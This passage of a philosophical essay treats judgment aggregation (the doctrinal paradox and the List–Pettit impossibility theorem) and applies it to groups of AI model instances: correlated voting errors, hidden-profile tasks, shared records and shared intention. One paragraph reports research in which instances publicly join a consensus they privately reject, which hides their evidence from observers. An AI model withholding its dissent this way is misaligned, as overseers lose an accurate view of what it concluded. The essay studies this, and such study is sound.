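Kornhauser later named this the doctrinal paradox. According to List, Vacca had already described a similar case in 1921. Pettit extended the problem to groups of every kind, partly through a retrial case like this one, discussed in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). It affects any group that has to give reasons for what it does, such as a promotions committee, a political party with a programme or a company with a charter.

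Mongin (2012) insists that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are different problems. In the doctrinal paradox, counting the same votes by issue or by outcome can lead to different verdicts. In the discursive dilemma, the majority judgments are inconsistent when taken together, which can happen without a legal rule or a distinction between premises and conclusions. List illustrates the dilemma with a government whose members fall into three equal camps. One camp thinks that the country can afford a budget deficit, that if so it should spend more on health care, and that it should therefore spend more. Another agrees that the country can afford a deficit but rejects the other two claims. The last accepts only the claim that if the country can afford a deficit, it should spend more. Majorities then accept that the country can afford a deficit and that if so it should spend more,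 but reject spending more. Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, is another instance of the same problem.

### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps majority voting is simply a poor method, and a cleverer one would avoid the problem. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no method can meet all of a short list of requirements. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more members who judge at least two separate propositions, p and q, together with "p and q" and its negation. In the software case, p is "the patch is correct", q is "the tests cover it", and "p and q" always has the same answer as "release it". An aggregation method takes the complete set of judgments each member holds and returns a set of judgments for the group. The requirements are:

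- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of opinions that the members might have, provided that each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so the group's judgments would stay the same if the members exchanged opinions with one another.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.
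- Complete and consistent group judgments: for each proposition, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, and everything it accepts can be true together.

In the 2002 paper, List and Pettit define consistency more narrowly, as never accepting both a proposition and its negation, but they also require the group to accept whatever follows from its judgments. Together, these two requirements have the same effect as the broader definition. Majority voting in a group with an odd number of members meets every requirement except consistency.

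The proof is short for three members. Systematicity means that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who supports it, and anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters. Two propositions with equally many supporters must therefore get the same verdict. Universal domain requires the method to handle the reviewers' votes, in which p has two supporters (A and B), q has two (A and C), and "not both" has two (B and C). The group must therefore accept all three or none of them, and it contradicts itself either way. If it accepts all three, it holds that p is true, that q is true, and that they are not both true. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept the negation of each, so it holds that p is false, that q is false, and that both are true.

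This argument does not assume that two votes out of three are enough for acceptance, so it also rules out unanimity, minority rule and every other threshold. For a larger odd number of members, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to "not both", so the three propositions still have equal support. With an even number of members, the argument needs only a tie in which half accept "both p and q" and half accept "not both", since the group must then accept both of these propositions or neither.

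Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this theorem "the first of a long list to come". Many of the later results drop or weaken one of its conditions, and List summarises several. Pauly and van Hees (2006) proved that dropping anonymity while keeping the other conditions leaves only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one fixed member's judgments.

A group of three reviewers, A, B and C, shows why. A set of reviewers is decisive if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those reviewers support it. By systematicity, the same sets are decisive for every proposition. If two sets are decisive, so is their overlap, because when one set supports p and the other supports q, the group has to accept "p and q", which only the reviewers in both sets support. The group must also accept either a proposition or its negation, so either A alone is decisive or B and C together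 are. In the second case, either B alone is decisive or A and C together are. If A and C are, then C alone is decisive, because C is the overlap of the two pairs. So some single reviewer is always decisive, and a similar step shows that the group must follow that reviewer whatever the others think.

Systematicity is the requirement most open to doubt, and List and Pettit acknowledge in a footnote that it is demanding. It has two parts. Independence requires the group to settle each proposition by its members' votes on that proposition alone, and neutrality requires the same standard for all propositions. A team can escape the 2002 theorem by giving up neutrality. Suppose that the reviewers' group accepts p, q or "p and q" only if everyone does, and otherwise accepts the negation. The group then holds that the patch is incorrect, that the tests do not cover it and that the company should not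 release it, which is consistent. This rule always gives consistent results, because everyone accepts "p and q" exactly when everyone accepts p and everyone accepts q. But it is strongly biased towards rejection, since one reviewer who doubts the patch is enough to make the group believe that it is faulty and to block the release.

The veto rule avoids inconsistency only while the list of questions is short. If the reviewers also have to judge whether at least one of the two conditions holds, all three will say yes, because A accepts both conditions, B thinks the patch is correct, and C thinks the tests cover it. Under the veto rule, the group then accepts that at least one condition holds while denying each of them. Later theorems show that no other choice of standards would help. When the propositions are linked closely enough, as they are with this question added, the only methods that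 satisfy independence, respect unanimous votes and always yield complete and consistent judgments are dictatorships. List credits this result to Dokow and Holzman, and a closely related one to Nehring and Puppe. Their theorems also show that any list of questions with looser links allows some method other than dictatorship, such as the veto rule for the shorter list.

### Ways out and their costs

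Groups do reach consistent decisions, and List and Pettit describe how. Every solution gives up at least one of the conditions, so a group has to decide which it can best do without.

The reviewers could vote only on the two conditions and infer the decision from the results. Under this premise-based procedure, the group accepts both conditions and the company releases the patch, although two of the three reviewers oppose it. The procedure can even commit a group to something that all its members oppose. In an example from List and Pettit, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of the three voters rejects a different condition, so all of them oppose the sacrifice. Each condition still has a majority, so the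 procedure commits the group to giving up the pay rise.

The procedure violates systematicity, because the group judges the conditions by vote and the conclusion by inference. It also depends on agreement about which propositions are the premises. Members could disagree about this even for the software release, where the premises seem obvious. A reviewer who has seen similar patches cause trouble might be most confident that the company should hold this one back, and infer that something must be wrong with the patch or the tests.

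More generally, a group can rank its questions, vote on the most important ones and let those answers settle the others. If the reviewers vote first on the patch and the tests, the group favours release. If they vote first on the patch and the release, it must conclude that the tests do not cover the patch. If they vote first on the tests and the release, it must conclude that the patch is incorrect. These outcomes match the opinions of A, B and C respectively, so whoever sets the order of the votes also chooses whose opinions the group adopts.

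Under a conclusion-based procedure, the reviewers vote only on the release, and the company holds the patch back. This follows the majority's view on the release, but the group has no view on what is wrong, so it has no basis for choosing between B, who would have the engineers write more tests, and C, who would have them fix the patch. In a 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither procedure is always better, and that judges who meet the paradox should openly vote on which one to use. But B and C can predict the result of each procedure, and if they vote for the one that gives the outcome they want, the extra vote will only repeat their majority against the release.

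A group can also require more than a simple majority. List showed that if the members vote on k propositions (counting a proposition and its negation as one), the results are always consistent when accepting a proposition requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. With three propositions, that is more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them. Since that member is consistent, the group's judgments are too. But they may be incomplete. With three reviewers, more than two thirds means all three, so the group in the software case reaches no judgment on anything.

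Larger groups do a little better. If seven reviewers out of ten accept the patch, seven accept the tests and four accept both, the group accepts each condition but has no judgment on the release, because neither the four votes for it nor the six against are enough. If the group also accepted whatever follows from its judgments, it would endorse the release on four votes out of ten. Having no judgment may be dangerous even when it is consistent. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, imagines three smoke sensors that trigger an alarm only if they all agree. If smoke has not yet reached one of them, the alarm stays off.

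A dictator removes the problem at once but violates anonymity. List and Pettit point out that real groups use milder versions. A board of directors may have the authority to step in only when the members' judgments conflict, and the members may be able to appeal its decision or vote it out. In a led team of AI instances, the lead could play this part. Unequal influence is not always a defect. Kornhauser and Sager argued in 1986 that when a court seeks the correct answer rather than a compromise between preferences, it would be good to let an infallible judge decide alone, and perhaps also a judge whom everyone knew to be much more competent than the rest. So anonymity is attractive for the reviewers only as long as nobody has reason to trust one of them more than the others.

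The last option is to keep majority voting but change the votes. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting produces consistent group judgments when the members' opinions show "unidimensional alignment". This means we can line up the members from left to right so that, for every proposition, all of its supporters stand on one side and all of its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's judgments match that member's and are just as consistent.

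No such line exists for A, B and C. But suppose B convinces C in discussion that the tests miss part of the patch, while C still thinks the patch is incorrect. The reviewers now line up as A, B, C, from the most to the least favourable. Majority voting gives B's opinions that the patch is correct, the tests do not fully cover it and the company should wait. Discussion may not always produce such a line, and List and Pettit express doubt about whether it reliably brings opinions together. A group that relies on it satisfies the other conditions only when its members happen to converge, and they may converge by giving way to one another without learning anything.

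### Why the group's attitudes depend on the whole set

A group that accepts both conditions and rejects the release has no stable answer about what to do. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent needs some way of keeping its judgments consistent, and that this changes how those judgments relate to its members' judgments. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. In *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2008), they claim that a rational group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments "setwise" and not "proposition-wise". This relation, also called holistic supervenience, means that the group's judgment on one proposition generally depends on its members' judgments on many.

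Two teams that both use the premise-based procedure can reach opposite conclusions even if, in each team, one member favours the release and two oppose it. The first team, made up of A, B and C, favours the release. In the second, one reviewer accepts both conditions and the other two accept only that the patch is correct. The condition about the tests therefore fails by two votes to one, and the team opposes the release. The members' votes on the two conditions determine these conclusions, but their opinions about the release do not.

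So a group whose judgments depend entirely on its members can still hold a view that most of them reject, or even, as with the pay rise, one that they all reject. People also disagree about whether such a view is a real attitude or only the output of a calculation, because it can be worked out from the votes and the procedure alone.

Groups also have to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit describe a party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June, after another vote, that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party treats its earlier announcements as binding, knowing what every member thinks in September is not enough to determine its position without the record of those announcements. This dependence on history could be stronger in a team of AI instances, where the members who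 made the earlier judgments may have finished their work and left only an entry in a shared file.

### Objections

In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) question whether groups should be held to the standards of individual reasoning. They discuss "integrity", the idea that a community's choices should be as constant and coherent as those we hope for from a single person. An ideal individual can make both their reasons and their decisions coherent. In a paradoxical case, a group can do this for its reasons by voting on them, or for its decisions by voting on those, but not for both, so they conclude that "perfect integrity is impossible for groups". They add that many group decisions do not call for shared reasons.

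In their example, Patricia, Lisa and Jane are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, but Patricia thinks it is better at the bistro and Lisa thinks it is better at the rib restaurant. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but cares only about convenience, and the bistro is around the corner. So one majority holds that food is what matters, another that the rib restaurant has the better food, and a third wants to go to the bistro. Clearly the friends should go to the bistro, and it would be bizarre to discount Jane's vote because of her reason for it.

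The restaurant is a weak counterexample to List and Pettit because the friends are combining preferences. Kornhauser and Sager themselves distinguish these from judgments, which are right or wrong by a standard outside the person who makes them. Jane is the final authority on what she wants for dinner, but a reviewer can be wrong about whether the patch is correct. Kornhauser and Sager's claim about integrity is a stronger objection. List and Pettit agree that a group cannot follow the majority on everything, and reply that it can be consistent if it overrules some majorities. But their theorem doesn't determine which ones it should overrule. Pettit prefers to decide by reasons, because he thinks a group may impose something on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to principles that require it. This argument is about legitimate government and may have little force for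 a software team, where a mistaken release does more harm than a delay.

One could also object that holism does not strictly follow from the theorem. Under a dictatorship, the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on one member's judgment on that proposition. Under the veto rule on a short list of questions, it depends only on all the members' judgments on that proposition. List and Pettit allow for this by claiming only that a group's judgment cannot "generally" be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition. Their conclusion is well supported for groups that give several members a say, expect any pattern of disagreement and face many connected questions. An ensemble that votes on a single yes-or-no question is not such a group, and its verdict is not holistic.

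Some philosophers draw the opposite lesson from the same results. They argue that a group's attitudes must follow from its members' attitudes by a fixed rule, such as majority voting, and that if the rule yields contradictions, groups are irrational agents. List and Pettit would reply that a group could hardly use contradictory judgments to guide action. This seems right for the reviewers, whose judgments count both for and against the release. It is less clear for a group with a thousand judgments and a contradiction among a few peripheral ones, since people often live with such contradictions.

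The argument also assumes classical logic, and Porello proposes to keep majority voting and change the logic instead. In the family of logics he uses, "and" splits into two connectives. The first version of "p and q" holds if a majority supports p and a majority, possibly a different one, supports q. The second holds only if a single majority supports both. The reviewers as a group accept the first version and reject the second, without contradiction. This describes the situation precisely, but the company still has to decide which "and" its release rule contains. That seems to be the same choice as before, between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures.

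A more practical worry is that members may not vote sincerely. Suppose the team uses the premise-based procedure, and B wants to stop the release and guesses how the others will vote. B can vote that the patch is incorrect, against B's own opinion, and the release will fail. If C does the same with the tests, the group will reject both conditions, although two of the three reviewers believe each of them. This outcome is explained by what B and C wanted, not by the group's supposed beliefs about the patch. A defender of group agents can answer that the group's judgments depend on what its members submit, honest or not, and that a well-designed group gives them little reason to lie. Kornhauser and Sager think judges probably do vote strategically at times, but that doing so is at odds with the job of judging. Under the conclusion-based procedure, B and C would gain nothing by lying, because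 the group would count only their votes on the release, but the group would then have no beliefs about the patch.

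## When do instances of one model hold beliefs as a group?

The three reviewers of the software patch contradicted themselves as a group because their opinions differed. Instances of one model share their weights and often have nearly the same instructions, so they may rarely disagree in this way. But agreement alone does not give the group a belief. If someone asks a thousand unconnected instances of Claude whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain, all will say yes. Each answer comes from training and would be the same if the other 999 instances did not exist.

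A collection holds a belief as a unit if it can revise the belief when evidence comes in, keep it consistent with its other beliefs, and act on it. One test is to correct one instance and see whether the others change. Suppose the thousand instances are writing software with a library in which a function was recently renamed. They all use the old name because only that name appeared in their training data. When a user points out the mistake to one instance, it uses the new name for the rest of that conversation, while the other 999 go on using the old one. They are like people who learned chemistry from the same textbook, including its misprints. The model's developer can correct the mistake by retraining the model, but that correction comes from outside the group and reaches each instance separately.

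Individual people can fail the test, as when someone hears that a shop has moved but walks to the old address the next morning out of habit. Passing is therefore a matter of degree for a collection too. A crowd can also pass for the wrong reason, since a false rumour spreads as easily as a correction. So the other instances should change because of the evidence behind the correction, and should not change when there is none.

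### The risk of the dilemma among copies

A group can hardly act on contradictory beliefs, so it matters how often the discursive dilemma arises. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated its probability. Suppose that three instances judge whether the patch is correct and whether the tests cover it, and accept the release if and only if they accept both conditions. Each instance is equally likely to accept or reject each condition, independently of its other answer and of the other instances. An instance then has four equally likely sets of opinions, so three instances have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations. The dilemma arises only when one instance accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The instances can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability is 6/64,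 or 9.4%.

The risk grows with the size of the group, from 21.6% for 11 members to almost exactly 25% for 51 or more. In a large group whose members are equally likely to accept or reject each condition, a majority accepts each condition half the time, and so accepts both a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both conditions themselves, so a majority nearly always opposes the release.

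Now suppose that, with probability r, all the instances give one shared verdict on the whole set of questions, and that otherwise they judge independently as before. A shared verdict is as consistent as the single opinion it repeats, so the dilemma can arise only when the instances judge independently. The risk is therefore multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.8, it falls from 9.4% to 1.9% for three instances, and from 25% to 5% for a large group. The risk falls because the instances agree more often, not because they reason together. A thousand unconnected instances would be just as consistent, and correcting one would still leave the others unchanged.

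This calculation treats every case as either settled or a coin toss, but many cases lie in between. When instances of one model receive the same text and answer separately, they are independent draws from a single set of probabilities, which the weights and the text determine. List's calculations also cover this situation. Suppose each instance has a 30% chance of accepting both conditions, 25% of accepting only the first, 25% of accepting only the second and 20% of accepting neither. Each condition then has 55% support, but the release has only 30%. The risk of the dilemma is 11% with three instances, 71% with 101, and over 99% with 1,001, so adding instances doesn't remove the contradiction when the model's probabilities favor each condition but not the release. If the chances are instead 55% for both conditions, 20% for only the first, 20% for only the second and 5% for neither, the risk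 falls from 13% with three instances to less than 0.1% with 1,001.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a more optimistic result. If the members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, the risk of inconsistency approaches zero as the group grows, because the majority converges on the truth, which is consistent. But being more likely right than wrong on every question is a demanding requirement. Suppose the patch is correct, the tests cover it, and an instance has a 60% chance of recognising each of these facts. It then accepts both only 36% of the time, so it is usually wrong about the release. In his earlier paper, List shows that when both conditions for release are met, a large group of such members is almost certain to contradict itself if each member's chance of being right about each condition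 is between 50% and about 71%.

Nobody seems to have measured how often language models' votes produce the dilemma. Most voting ensembles would not reveal it, because their members vote only on a final answer.

### What agreement costs

Instances of one model can make the same choice even when nothing in their instructions points to it. When Anthropic started 30 instances at the same time and had them build a game together, 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The company warns that when one instance makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. The 18 instances clearly had the same idea of a good name, but they did not share a belief about which names were taken, or they would have chosen different ones.

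Agreement of this kind weakens the main argument for voting ensembles, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. If the voters judge independently and all have the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half, then the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. The voters' errors tend to cancel out when they are independent but not when they are shared.

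The table shows how often a majority is right when each instance is right 60% of the time. In the correlated case, all instances give one shared verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise, so the correlation between any two of them is 0.5.

| Number of instances | Majority right, independent | Majority right, correlation 0.5 | Effective number at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 1 |
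| 3 | 65% | 62% | 1.5 |
| 11 | 75% | 68% | 1.83 |
| 45 | 91% | 76% | 1.96 |
| Limit as the group grows | 100% | 80% | 2 |

The effective number comes from a formula for correlated samples that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If each pair of estimates has correlation c, the average has (1 + (n − 1)c)/n of that variance, so it is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent estimates. For n = 45 and c = 0.5, that is 45/23, or about 2, and adding instances cannot raise it above 1/c. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of models that grade answers. Because the formula measures precision, a majority can be more accurate than the effective number suggests. In the table, 45 correlated instances are about as accurate as 11 independent ones.

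Dietrich and List adapt the jury theorem to voters who share evidence, discussion and circumstances by treating these as part of the situation the voters face. The voters' judgments may well be independent given the whole situation, but most voters will be wrong when the situation is misleading. If favourable situations are at least as likely as equally misleading ones, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. For copies of a model, the weights are also part of the situation. If the model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer to a question and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, the majority of a large ensemble will almost never be right.

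*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect in small models. On most problems in a set of hard science questions, a vote among 64 samples from one model was less accurate than a single sample. Neither the level of agreement in a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual words reliably identified the problems where voting would help. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines the reasons samples give for a unanimous answer to a medical question. If the answer rests on knowledge, the samples should cite the same mechanism, but if it rests on an error in the training data, each sample has to make up its own justification. The method also tests whether the unanimous answer survives contrary evidence, which amounts to a correction test on the whole ensemble.

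Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored the answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent voters with the same individual error patterns. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. A group that treated such agreement as nine independent confirmations would be far too confident.

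Discussion can raise the correlation further. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of small open models. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice after seeing the others' answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, agreement was already 0.97 (1 is complete agreement) before the copies saw each other's answers. On mathematical word problems, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78, and the team's answers became about as varied as those of 1.8 independent members. More copies changed a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse, but the teams did no better than a control in which each copy reread only its own earlier answer, so most of the benefit that people attribute to debate came from a second look.

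Among the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) also favours diverse teams, because uniform groups settle too early on whatever looks promising. For example, most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid for decades, and the correct explanation, a bacterial infection, survived only because a few dissenters kept working on it. But diversity also brings the dilemma back. When members judge more independently, their votes contain more information, but the team contradicts itself more often and so has a greater need for a procedure to keep its judgments consistent.

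### Facts that only one instance has

Copies with the same weights can still have different information in their contexts, so a group could know more than any member. Psychologists study this in humans with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that every member has favour a wrong option, but members can identify the right one by pooling the facts that each holds alone. Each member therefore has information that could correct the others, and the group succeeds only if members share it and take it into account.

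*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four instances must choose one of three places of refuge. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each instance also knows one fact that the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

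Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single instances with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Most of these models are now more than a year old, but a newer study by Anthropic found the same gap. Groups of four chose between two options, with 400 episodes for each model. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models scored 17% to 36%, which is worse than guessing, because the shared facts led them to the wrong option. Single instances with all the facts scored close to 100%. Anthropic reports that performance rises with model intelligence, so the problem may shrink, but even the best groups did not use everything their members knew.

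To find out where the corrections got lost, Li and colleagues ran variants of three tasks with GPT-4.1, whose groups were right 23.3% of the time in the standard setting. When each instance had to state all its facts in the first round, the score rose to 96.7%. The instances could combine the facts once they had them, so the groups failed because their members did not share what they knew. Telling the instances to share all information raised the score only to 46.7%, and telling them that their information might differ raised it to 36.7%. Making one of the four an outspoken dissenter more than doubled the score, to 49.2%, but adding a second dissenter lowered it to 34.2%. Longer discussion did not help, and the score was lower after 20 rounds than after 15.

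Human groups have the same weakness. On the three tasks, they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% when every member had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found people spend much more of a discussion on what everyone knows than on what only one person knows. Failing a hidden-profile task shows that a group's view can remain what its members thought at the start. It does not show that the group has no beliefs, just as a bad decision does not show that a committee has none.

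Conversation can also hide what the members think. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares what instances state publicly in each round with what they answer in private. If an instance joins a consensus that it privately rejects, an observer who sees only the public statements will overestimate how much the members agree. The group might still act on the consensus, as a cabinet acts on a policy that some ministers dislike, but it would do so without having weighed the dissenter's evidence.

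### What a shared record adds

A correction made in discussion is lost when the instances end, but a shared memory or common log can carry it to instances that start later. However, a record contains only what someone adds to it. After each round in another HiddenBench variant, a separate instance summarised everything the others had said. The groups were right only 10% of the time because the decisive facts had never come up, so the summaries could not include them.

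The kind of message that goes into the record also matters. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one instance that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type the warehouse delivered. Whichever type each instance knows, it thinks there is a 50% chance that the two match, so the instances learn nothing by exchanging probabilities, but they can tell whether the types match by exchanging the types themselves. In a harder version with 60 cases, combining the instances' probabilities by the best available formula gave 44 correct answers, and passing on the specifications gave 60. Similarly, a voting ensemble combines its members' verdicts and discards their reasons, so it can miss a conclusion that the members' facts jointly imply.

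An instance can also misuse a complete record. In another of Chu and Shen's experiments, an instance received a compressed table of 1,024 entries and had to use one. It was right in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it had more room to reason. So copying all the facts into every context does not guarantee that each instance will act on them.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to the correction test, reported in *Right Answers, Wrong States*. They divided the facts about a patient or a disaster among several instances, gave one instance misleading evidence, and added false statements to the information that all of them shared. After the instances had worked together, their average scores across 21 combinations of model and setting were 14.3% for identifying the unreliable source, 43.1% for the accuracy of the shared information, and 64.7% for answering the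 question correctly.

The groups often answered correctly because the question did not depend on the false statements, but those statements stayed in the record for later use. When the researchers asked for broader treatment plans based on the faulty records, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on accurate records. An observer who checked only the first answer would have greatly overestimated how well the groups understood the patient. Results improved on all three measures when the instances had to resolve conflicts between sources, check each shared fact against the trustworthy sources, and rebuild the record before answering. The largest gain was in identifying the unreliable source.

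These failures suggest that a group needs rules for changing its record, as well as the record itself. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such rules and defines a belief as a commitment that rests on evidence and guides later action. The proposed system keeps these commitments in a structured record, and a filter limits or rejects weakly supported changes. The filter would guard against the false rumour that passes a naive correction test. It could also block a true correction from an instance that cannot yet prove its case, such as the dissenter in a hidden-profile task.

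### Belief in the four arrangements

Unconnected instances do not hold beliefs as a group. They may all have the same belief, and an observer can predict one instance's answer from another's, but correcting one does not change the others.

A voting ensemble makes a judgment in the limited sense that its verdict comes from the voting procedure rather than from any one instance. If eleven instances split six to five, correcting one and repeating the vote may change the verdict, but the other ten will vote as before. The ensemble also doesn't retain the verdict after the vote. If the clinic in the earlier example records the verdict and uses it in treatment, the belief is better ascribed to the clinic. An ensemble would come closer to having beliefs of its own if later votes started from a record of earlier ones and a rule kept all the verdicts consistent.

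Peer teams vary more than the other arrangements. A team that only talks may do little more than confirm what its members thought at the start, as most of the hidden-profile groups did. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem on Prove2Me did much better. The platform's rule for marking statements as proved amounts to a premise-based procedure in which Lean checks the premises. The rule put the final conclusion in the team's record before any member had reported it. The instance that had approved the false lemma withdrew its approval because it found mistakes in its own argument, which is the kind of change the test requires. Both cases support the claim that the team had beliefs about the state of the proof, though the claim is weaker for matters that Lean could not check, such as the outdated estimate in the shared plan.

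In a led team, the result of the test depends on which instance receives the correction. If the lead learns that an assumption is false, it can change every later assignment, even if the helpers never learn why. A helper's discovery affects the others only if the helper reports it or writes it into a shared record. The lead can reduce this problem by asking its helpers for information. Chu and Shen gave one instance a table of service decisions and told another which entry mattered. With a tight limit on message length, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second instance asked for the entry, and 74 when the first sent as much of the table as it could. The advantage disappears if the second instance doesn't ask, as happened with a smaller Gemma model in 32 of 50 cases. A lead that asks well can gather what its helpers know into one context, but if the helpers can't access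 the result, the belief may be only the lead's.

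## When do instances share an intention?

A team with a common record may hold beliefs as a unit, but beliefs lead to action only when combined with goals. Suppose fifty instances of one model are each told to find security flaws in a program. Their intentions match, but they may not intend anything together. The word "we" can describe either case. In *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, Ludwig (2007) points out that "we sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, possibly in different cities (the distributive reading), or that we sang it together (the collective reading). On the collective reading, "we intend to sing the anthem" expresses a joint intention, which many philosophers call a shared intention.

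Theories of joint intention assume that each participant can intend things. Ludwig holds that a mental state must be conscious or tend to produce conscious states. On that view, AI instances without consciousness have no intentions, individual or shared. By List and Pettit's functional standard, an instance has intentions if it settles on a plan, looks for means to carry it out and rejects options that would defeat it. Many instances now do this for hours at a time.

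### Intentions in the form "we"

Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, argues that collective intentions are primitive, so no set of "I intend" statements adds up to one. His main example, which Ludwig quotes, compares the people who run for shelter in the park with dancers in an outdoor ballet, who run to the same spot because the choreography calls for it. The two groups could move in exactly the same way, so Searle locates the difference in what they intend. Each dancer has a "we-intention" and runs as part of what the group is doing.

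The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes another example, about a graduating class at a business school. Every graduate has learned Adam Smith's theory that people who pursue their own profit end up helping humanity. Each intends to be selfish and thereby do his part, and they may all believe that their classmates intend the same. They still don't act together. Searle concludes that they aren't cooperating, and that beliefs about one another's intentions can't make them cooperate.

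Copies of one model resemble this class. Training gave them the same aims, and they may well have information that other copies exist. Even if a million unconnected instances of Claude each try to help one user, and each would agree that Claude does some good this way, they are like graduates pursuing separate careers.

On Searle's account, only individuals have we-intentions, and a person can have one while mistaken about everyone else. I might think that we are pushing your stalled car when you are only stretching your calves against it before a run. An instance could make the same mistake. If its prompt describes it as one of fifty and the developer never starts the other forty-nine, it may still write "we" and leave half the program to the others. The words "we" and "our" in the Fermat instances' messages are therefore evidence of how each instance understood its task, but not of how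 the instances were related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle does not say how different people's we-intentions must fit together.

### Plans that interlock

The philosopher Michael Bratman tries to build shared intentions out of ordinary ones. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, describes two friends walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside at about the same speed. All three avoid bumping into one another. Each does what seems best given what the others are doing, and this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Game theorists call such a stable pattern of choices an equilibrium. The stranger is part of the equilibrium but isn't walking with the friends, so something else must make the friends' walk a joint activity.

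Bratman proposes seven conditions, which he offers as sufficient for a shared intention and not as the only possible way to have one:

- Each friend intends that the two of them walk.
- Each intends that this should happen partly because the other intends it too. Someone who announces "we are going for a walk" while twisting the other's arm fails this condition.
- Each intends that their detailed plans should fit together. If two people intend to travel to New York, one by train and one by car, they have a conflict to resolve, and tricking the other onto the train does not count as resolving it.
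- Each is ready to help the other if necessary, at least when helping costs little.
- Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does.
- Each responds to the other's intentions and actions in ways that keep the joint activity going.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

The stranger may expect the friends to keep walking without intending that they do, and might even be looking for a way to delay them. Someone who intends the joint walk will look for ways to bring it about and rule out anything that would spoil it. This is how Bratman explains coordination between people in terms of each person's own rationality. If my plan includes your plan, I have to make the two consistent, just as I have to make my own plans for an afternoon consistent.

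The philosopher David Velleman objects that people can intend only what they take to be theirs to settle, and no participant can settle a joint activity alone. Bratman replies that a participant need only predict reliably that the other person will act suitably, just as someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if the forecast is good. Copies of a model may be unusually well placed to make such predictions, because an instance can treat its own response to an instruction as evidence of how the others will respond. But the stranger on Fifth Avenue can also predict the friends' steps, so accurate prediction alone does not make an intention shared.

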